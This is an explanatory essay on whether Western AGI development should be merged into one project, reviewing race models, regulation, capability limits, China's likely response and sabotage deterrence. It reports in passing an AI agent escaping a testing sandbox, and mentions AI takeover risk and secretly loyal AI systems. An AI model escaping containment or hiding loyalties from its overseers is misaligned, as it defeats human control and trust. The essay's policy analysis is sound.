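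In Cotton-Barratt's account of corruption, most people stay fairly decent because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Hiding one's real motives is hard, so it is often easier to become a better person than to pretend to be one. Someone with enough power no longer depends on these rewards, and hears less criticism because others are afraid to offer it. People who are willing to act unethically may also be more likely to get power, and then to find excuses for what they did. Cotton-Barratt expects the same of organisations, and thinks a project with great power would attract people who want to control it.

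This theory is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Cotton-Barratt says he worked it out partly by thinking it through and partly by questioning language models about prominent theories of power. But if it is right, choosing good leaders for a single project would not be enough, because they might become worse once in charge.

He thinks having several projects would deal with much of the problem. The projects would compete to sell their services, which would give everyone else more bargaining power. Customers could demand strong evidence that an AI system wasn't secretly loyal to its developer. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. But they might collude, and he considers even three projects a lot of centralisation. For people outside America, three American projects under one government could still mean domination by a single country.

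Cotton-Barratt wrote the essay as a deliberately one-sided warning. He accepts that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best option, because separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. He would have more trust in a decision to create one if the people making it understood the problems with a single project. He worries that people will do atrocious things while telling themselves they are making the world safer.

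### Thierer's case against government control

Thierer, whose essay appeared on 8 June 2026, belongs to a different tradition. He cares about free markets and free speech, and hardly discusses AI takeover or superintelligence. He opposes both outright and "soft" nationalisation, in which the government takes shares or a portion of the profits.

He describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and no official could have picked them in advance. A government that partly owned the industry would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. He expects America to lose ground to other countries as a result.

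This problem would be worse with a single project, because nobody else in the West would be trying the approaches it rejected. It would also be hard to tell how well the project was doing. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, observes that Soviet planners had no benchmarks for judging factories when technology was changing. People running a lone AGI project might likewise not realize that its safety tests were worse than those a competitor would have developed. Frey has similar fears about AI being concentrated in a few big technology companies, so a few large competitors may not be enough to keep innovation going.

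Thierer's argument about speech is the closest to Davidson and Hadshar's. People increasingly use AI to find and produce information, and officials with a stake in an AI company could influence its models' output. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Thierer expects similar pressure over the output of AI systems. With many independent models, people who distrusted one could consult another.

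Some of these arguments support independence from the government more than having several developers. Thierer would object to six half-nationalised companies just as strongly as to one. Mark Dalton made a similar case against government shareholding in the R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), after OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake.

Thierer would also disagree with Davidson and Hadshar about how to regulate several projects. He complains of licensing and compliance requirements, while they rely on regulation to limit racing. Someone like Wentworth, who hopes that centralising would slow AI down, could accept everything Thierer says about stagnation and count it as a reason to merge the projects.

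### How sure Davidson and Hadshar are

Forethought published the note as rough research. Overall, its authors think it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", and they say nobody should be very confident that it would be good. Their best guess, which they also describe as very uncertain, is that centralising is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration".

The guess depends on the benefits of merging being small as well as on the harm being large. Davidson and Hadshar don't think a merger would much reduce the risk of AI takeover, because they expect China to speed up in response and expect regulation to control the worst racing among American companies. For similar reasons, they doubt that it would make America much more likely to reach AGI first. They also think several projects could protect their model weights well enough. They list these ways in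 which they could be wrong:

- It may be possible to secure one project but not several. They don't see why the government couldn't protect several, but say they aren't experts on security.
- Regulation may do little about racing among Western companies. Good regulation is difficult, especially in a field as new as catastrophic risks from AI.
- China may speed up less than America does, perhaps because it lacks computing power. A merger would then increase America's lead and reduce the risk of AI takeover.
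- Someone may find a reliable way for a single project to sell advanced AI widely without making a coup more likely. They hadn't seen a convincing plan.
- AI takeover, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, may be a big enough danger to outweigh power concentration. They doubt it but haven't modelled it, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates.
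- A very good single project may turn out to be achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects may be bad. They find this plausible, but good versions of either would need a competent government, so a country that could manage one could probably manage the other.
- Centralisation may be closer to inevitable than they think.

One commenter thought the whole argument depended on the estimate of under 10%, since it hardly matters which people hold power if AI systems are going to take it from them. Hadshar replied that a much higher estimate still wouldn't make merging clearly good, because a merger might intensify the race with China and so make AI takeover more likely. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend mostly on a prediction about how China would behave.

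A year after the note, Hadshar held much the same view, telling 80,000 Hours that a Manhattan Project for AI would probably be bad, particularly if it involved only the United States and one company. She and her colleague Will MacAskill favoured an international body that would contract the work out to several companies. She added that this would not keep the companies evenly matched if one pulled far ahead in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

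Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. A single project could be an accountable institution or an unchecked monopoly, and regulation of several projects could prevent disasters or merely waste their safety staff's time. Rather than campaign for one arrangement, they recommend work that would improve both, such as finding ways to prevent secret loyalties and cheaper ways to protect model weights. A commenter who questioned many of their assumptions agreed with this advice. The commenter expected the president and a few close advisers to decide whether to centralise, but to leave the details to people lower down, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

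## Whether merging would reduce racing among Western developers

A merged project would have no Western competitor, so merging would almost certainly reduce racing among Western developers. But in the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar think there would be "maybe not a lot less" racing. They compare one project with several well-regulated developers that also compete to look safe. Whether they are right depends on how much danger comes from having many competitors, and whether rules could remove that danger without a merger.

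### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

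Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows either team's skill, both choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But the cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, and this lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. Each team therefore keeps cutting safety until s is ½, at which point the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

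With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 still adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning, but the extra danger matters only one time in five. The teams keep cutting until s is ⅕, and the risk of disaster is 80%. In general, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, and it falls to zero once µ is at least as large as en. The formula doesn't apply to a single team, which would win whatever it did and so would choose complete safety.

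Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when each team knows its own skill, and when each team knows every team's skill. The table uses their formulas with µ still at 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
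| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows someone is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than precautions. In that case, the winner among many teams is likely to be a skilled one that had no need to gamble. For example, if µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

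Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, both to reduce the number of teams and to reduce enmity. But their model probably overstates the benefits of merging. In the model, a lone team can eliminate the risk by choosing complete safety, whereas a real project might take every precaution it knew of and still build a misaligned AI. The model also leaves out customers and regulators who might reward care, agreements between teams, and what the winner does with its power after succeeding. A Western merger also wouldn't leave only one team if China had another. If five American teams merged and one Chinese team stayed outside, the risk of disaster under the simple formula would fall from 83% to 50%.

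### How the number of developers matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, presents a newer model with more realistic timing. It covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer would ruin them all, but a developer that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

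In this model, a developer will delay another month only if that reduces the accumulated danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of developers, r is their monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much arriving early helps a developer win the prize. With three developers and Gan's other figures, the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because nobody could get ahead by hurrying and the industry would count the whole danger. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. The table gives Gan's calculated outcomes.

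| Developers | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, with a common rule that can delay them by up to a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, with a common rule and no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Putting N = 1 into the formula also gives 0.25%, so in this model a single project would go at the same pace as several developers under a common rule. Even the one-year rule does slightly better than cutting the number of developers to two.

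The percentages are only illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three developers race at the assumed speed. If the risk started at 25% instead, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%. The model covers developers within one country and leaves out the possibility that slowing them down would help foreign competitors.

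Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so they may as well try to win. With fewer firms, extra resources can reduce the danger by leaving more for safety, which is a point in favour of a merger that pools the companies' chips.

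*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, found nearly the opposite. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a developer more competitive, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the danger to everyone. The danger is lowest with one developer and highest with two. Adding more developers beyond two makes them less reckless, because a small advantage is then less likely to change who wins. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the benefit of loosening restrictions is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five.

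This result depends on how much winning is worth relative to the harm of a catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times that harm, Polborn's condition implies that five developers would be more reckless than two. But few people would value winning that highly if the catastrophe were human extinction, so the warning about having only two developers deserves some weight. An American merger could leave just two, the merged project and one large Chinese competitor.

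Two competitors might slow down without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets too far beyond the safe level risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety knowledge or the other firm catches up. The follower always races. According to Gan's summary of their findings, permanent racing is possible when the danger is low but not when it is high. Pacing is harder to keep up if the firms can hide what they have built.

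People playing such games also seem to take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that losing players were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also took account of their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game in which a safe move takes a company forward one step, while an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps but increases its risk of a setback. A company two steps behind a careful leader can therefore catch up in four rounds by making unsafe moves. If real companies behave like this, closing struggling companies might reduce racing more than merging the two leaders would. However, a game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars and perhaps their own survival at stake.

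### Rivalry inside a single project

Forethought points out that teams within a merged project could still race each other. They might compete for chips, promotion, or the chance to lead the next big training run. But a losing team wouldn't go bankrupt, and the project's leaders could see every team's results and tell them all to stop. This rivalry would probably be much milder than rivalry between companies, unless the leaders encouraged it to meet a deadline they had promised to politicians.

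A more serious problem is that merging only pre-training would leave companies competing in the later stages. In Forethought's design of this kind, the private companies that adapted the shared models could compete over reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. If a lot of a model's dangerous capability comes from reinforcement learning, this kind of merger would leave much of the racing in place. The central project could prevent this by controlling the later stages too, but then the companies would do little more than sell its models.

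### Competition to be safer

Companies can also compete on safety. Forethought expects them to scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would remove much of this competition along with the racing, so it would improve safety less than reducing racing alone would.

An essay from the Civitas Institute lists consumers' knowledge of risks as the first condition for a competitive market to produce aligned AI. It is optimistic about this condition, partly because researchers publish studies of how models behave and a California law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose some safety information. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, is less definite, noting that companies' commercial strategies may lead customers to demand either more or less safety and security.

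Even well-informed customers would pay for too little protection against a catastrophe. A bank will pay extra for an AI system that doesn't lose its money, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, since many of AI's possible harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers. Competition should therefore improve reliability more than protection against the worst outcomes.

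Recent evidence about developers' behaviour is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of its AI research was done by AI, how well the company oversaw its AI agents, and how it used its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI published a record of how its pre-training had improved since GPT-3.5. This prompted Kaplan to reply with Anthropic's record, and he remarked that developers rarely share this kind of data.

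But competition also limits how open the companies are willing to be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A single project would have no Western competitors, but it could justify the same secrecy by pointing to Chinese developers.

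Despite the competition, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was more cautious than the simplest race models would predict, but losing ground to competitors makes the next pause harder to justify to investors.

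*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is bleaker, describing competing firms that mostly plan to deal with catastrophic risks when they get to them. The International AI Safety Report finds that careful firms may be at a disadvantage. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report found limited evidence that these work in the long term. None of this isolates the effect of rivalry, because there is no Western monopolist to compare the companies with. Still, the evidence suggests more clearly that competition has improved what companies disclose than that it has led them to slow down.

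### Agreed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They also credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. They thus want to keep several developers but stop them from racing past the point where people can control the results.

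They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If it raised that probability to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. Lower scores are better, so a capability limit would be a score that developers agreed not to go below. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin notes, they don't say what the limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

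Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In his version, each company could adopt the common limits individually and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Economists disagree about how much such a promise would achieve if only one company kept it. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three developers slows almost to a stop, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the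 reduction from binding all three. Gan also expects a voluntary agreement on speed to fail, because each company would gain by breaking it. The safety accord that companies signed at the White House in September doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit. It measures only the result of pre-training, so it misses much of what makes models capable, and companies could easily game it. A limit would also shift the race to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its perplexity.

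An alternative is to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety work and outside use of the models, partly because outside access spreads power and information. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape. This is a sensible way to make evasion harder, but someone would still need to see inside the companies to enforce it.

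### Making the limits law

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the publication Transformer.

The three proposals would affect racing in different ways. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but by then the company would already have trained the model and might be using it for its own research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Gan's common rule because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government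 evaluators inside the companies. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in Gan's model the entire dangerous period lasts 18 months when three developers race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation with some of the same features. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include embedded evaluators with access like an employee's and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies may have selfish reasons to support rules like these, even if they would not follow them alone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a firm might want common constraints because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

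Legislation from Congress would also help with antitrust law, because competitors would not need to agree among themselves to slow down. Such an agreement might be illegal, and Gan notes that even the White House accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Other options are less direct. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers requiring frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Insurers would then demand a minimum level of safety from every company, and unlike the developers, they wouldn't have to choose between spending on safety and spending on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a possible benefit in a cautious public project that competes with the private ones. It would offer a safer route to AGI and might encourage the other developers to take more care, and governments could set it up without closing any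 company.

### When rules become central control

A regulator that could limit every developer's progress would have a lot of power. It would decide how capable any Western model could be, and its evaluators would know what every company had built. This gives some force to the objection that strict regulation already amounts to centralisation.

Forethought's answer that several organisations would still do their own pre-training is persuasive about who would hold the technology, but less persuasive about who would control its pace. If all the developers had to follow the same timetable, they would lose much of the independence that separate companies are supposed to have, though they could still challenge the regulator in court or warn the public about it. The Civitas Institute essay also objects that regulation can protect established companies from new competitors, just as a merger can.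 If only five companies could afford to comply with a speed limit on development, the limit would preserve those five, but a new competitor would probably not emerge.

A merger's main advantage over rules is easier enforcement. Gan points out that when every company obeys a speed limit, any one can still get ahead by secretly breaking it. Inspectors would have to detect this quickly, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that companies will resist publishing the evidence others would need to check the inspectors' work. The leaders of a single project could look at what their own teams were doing.

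But companies might race harder while they waited for a merger. If the government planned to close every project except the leading one, each company would have a very strong reason to be ahead when the government chose.

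## How China would respond, and whether the models could be kept from theft

A merger of American developers could leave the world less safe if China responded by racing harder. Davidson and Hadshar think that racing between the two countries depends mainly on the size of America's lead. If America were a year ahead, it could stop for six months to study a worrying result and still reach AGI first, which it couldn't do if it were only a week ahead. So speeding up early might reduce racing overall, because a longer lead would let America go slowly later, once AI had become dangerous.

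They expect this to work best when the winner takes nearly everything, both sides act rationally, and the lead that people perceive matches the real one. They suspect that mistakes about the lead would just add noise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a reason to think the mistakes would tend to make China seem closer than it is. Much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Officials who believe China is close behind will hurry even if it isn't.

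A lead also helps only if the government is willing to use it. Aschenbrenner hoped that America would use part of its lead for safety and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that, for this to work, China would have to let America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. America would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it with bearable losses. Washington would also have to want safety rules, and they doubt that an administration seeking "global AI dominance" does. Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

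### What merging would do to the lead

The most obvious way a merger could lengthen the lead is by letting companies that now train similar models separately pool their chips in one larger effort. But a merger would also change several other things. The table uses invented numbers to show how the changes might combine, adding one in each row.

| What happens | America reaches AGI after | China reaches AGI after | American lead |
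|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| American companies merge, and pooled chips save 6 months | 30 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| China responds by speeding up by 6 months | 30 months | 42 months | 12 months |
| Bureaucracy and lost innovation cost America 4 months | 34 months | 42 months | 8 months |

In the third row, the lead is the same as it was at the start, but everyone has six months less to learn how to control AGI. The last row is about the worst outcome for people who wanted the merger for safety's sake, because America gives up a third of its lead and still reaches AGI earlier than it would have without merging.

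China might also merge its own developers, and Forethought suggests that China could do this faster and more efficiently than America. But China may not have enough chips to speed up by much, in which case the second row would be closer to the truth. China could also try to slow America down, and Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would hurt a merged project at least as much as separate companies, since the merged project's main advantage would be computing power.

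The project's purpose also matters, because a mandate to beat China would make pausing harder. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that the government might merge the companies to make AI safe, and that China would presumably react differently to that. One of the two agreed that this motive would make a difference but thought it a lot less likely, given how much talk of beating China there already was. If that is right, a merger would probably give America a longer lead only in circumstances that made it reluctant to use that lead to pause.

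### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, model the choice that the two governments face. Two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get a payoff of A, while the other gets a smaller payoff, B, from using the technology later. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons or war.

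If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%, and the other's rises by 0.5 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the result depends on whether that is more or less than c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives the expected payoffs for costs below and above 16.

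| Choices | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the one that accelerates, 34 for the other | 46 for the one that accelerates, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. With a cost of 30, neither would accelerate alone, because it would get 46 instead of 60. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would do the same, since 30 is better than 14. This is a coordination game, in which both countries can remain careful if each is confident that the other will.

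Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If p is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, care is stable between countries with fixed strategies when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is what a country earns in the meantime if both are careful, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With a cost of 10, C must exceed F by more than 6 if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, but by only about 0.7 if the chance is 10%. So restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Restraint also requires careful development to earn more in the short run than rushing ahead of a careful rival, which seems doubtful while customers favor the most capable models. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Mutual care then only has to earn more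 than mutual acceleration when AGI is unlikely in any one round.

They conclude that both countries will have reasons to accelerate until they recognise the dangers, know that the other recognises them too, and can check what the other is doing. This follows from the model, but it depends partly on the assumption, which they list as a limitation, that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country that expects its rival to accelerate loses nothing by joining in. If a second reckless programme added to the danger, holding back could be worthwhile even against a reckless rival.

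The countries in the model are also equals, so there is no lead for a merger to lengthen, but one is easy to add. Suppose the payoffs are as above, with a cost of 10, and America has an 80% chance of being first if both countries are careful. Accelerating alone would raise America's chance to 90%, which is worth only 8, so it wouldn't accelerate. If China accelerated alone, its chance would rise from 20% to 40%, which is worth 16, so it would. America would then accelerate too, because China would already have done the damage. A lead makes the leader less inclined to accelerate but may leave the follower as inclined as before, much as Fudenberg and Koh found for two firms. A merger that lengthened the lead would also need some way of reassuring China.

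### Why a crash programme might defeat itself

People who want America to race believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doesn't defend either belief, but argues that anyone who holds both should be frightened of racing.

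The main reason Katzke and Futerman give is the risk of war. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it came as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it could overcome nuclear deterrence. In that case, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping that the fighting stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war, though players risk much less than governments do.

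Even without a war, the sudden leap would leave very little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped. If the system stayed under control, the few people controlling it could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no race to win. America might keep its progress secret, but a project of this size would be visible from its energy use, buildings and the movements of its researchers. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

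Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the project's work, America gains little from having paid for it. Better security would protect America's lead but give China more reason to use force, and China may feel it has to attack when it would otherwise have been content to copy.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps these last two payoffs, but the text makes the meaning clear.) This has the same structure as RAND's coordination game, in which each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

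With these payoffs, America should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the low threshold depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, America would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. The case for holding back therefore depends on how dangerous victory would be, and people who want to race mostly think it would be safer than Katzke and Futerman do.

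One of their own examples shows how a rational government might race anyway. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control. America therefore goes ahead, and an agreement would change its decision only by reducing the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

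A supporter of racing could also reply that China may be unaware now but become aware in three years, and that a lead built in the meantime would then be very useful. This is a fair point, but it is a reason to work quietly, because few things would be more likely to alert China than Congress voting to merge America's AI companies.

Inspectors might struggle to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, because American companies already train their largest models to sell them, and one of these might turn out to be the dangerous one. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell the difference, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They acknowledge that their approach would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect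 that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Most of these dangers would exist without a merger, since five American companies on the verge of superintelligence would frighten China too. Merging would also clearly signal the government's intentions and, if the staff and chips moved to one place, create an easier target. If China could see that a merged project was moving slowly, it might be less frightened than it would be by five companies moving fast, though it isn't clear how China would come to trust what it saw.

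### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue more directly against a single American project. They imagine the government sending chips and top researchers to a desert compound to build superintelligence. They say satellites could easily find it, many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and its stated goal would be to dominate everyone else. They think China would act before the project succeeded.

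China would have many ways to disrupt the project short of war. Its spies could first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then quietly sabotage the training, so that the model performed poorly and nobody knew why. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which would help to hide the attack. If this failed, China could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. America could put the computers underground, though insiders and hackers could still reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

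America could do the same to China. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Neither country could rush to build superintelligence, because its rival would disable the attempt. They think this is already the default, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing which actions count as an escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting each other inspect them. This would appeal to someone who wants a pause, because the threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence without either country having to gain a lead first.

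Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat is that credible. They find it hard to imagine China or America going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. Politicians who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. If so, deterrence would be weakest early on, when an attack would be least dangerous, and strongest in the middle of a crisis.

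Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They think it would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects harder to find. They accept that sabotage could lead to a wider war but note that an AGI race could too. Both co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so the two sets of doubts are not independent.

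According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough that rival governments can watch each other's progress and interfere with it. A government that merged its developers to protect the weights from China would be trying to make security too strong to meet this condition. If it succeeded, China would lose these gentler options and have to choose between accepting American dominance and using force.

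Keeping several companies wouldn't remove the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that powerful corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects", and that a country should expect rivals to sabotage any project they find too dangerous. But an attacker would need to disable several developers in several places, which would take longer and be harder to hide. A merger would therefore probably make sabotage easier. In MAIM's terms that might be stabilising, though it isn't what most supporters of a national project want.

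### Whether China is already racing

All of these arguments depend on a guess about what China is doing now. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. They also don't see the degree of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States invented and spread almost all of the story of a race.

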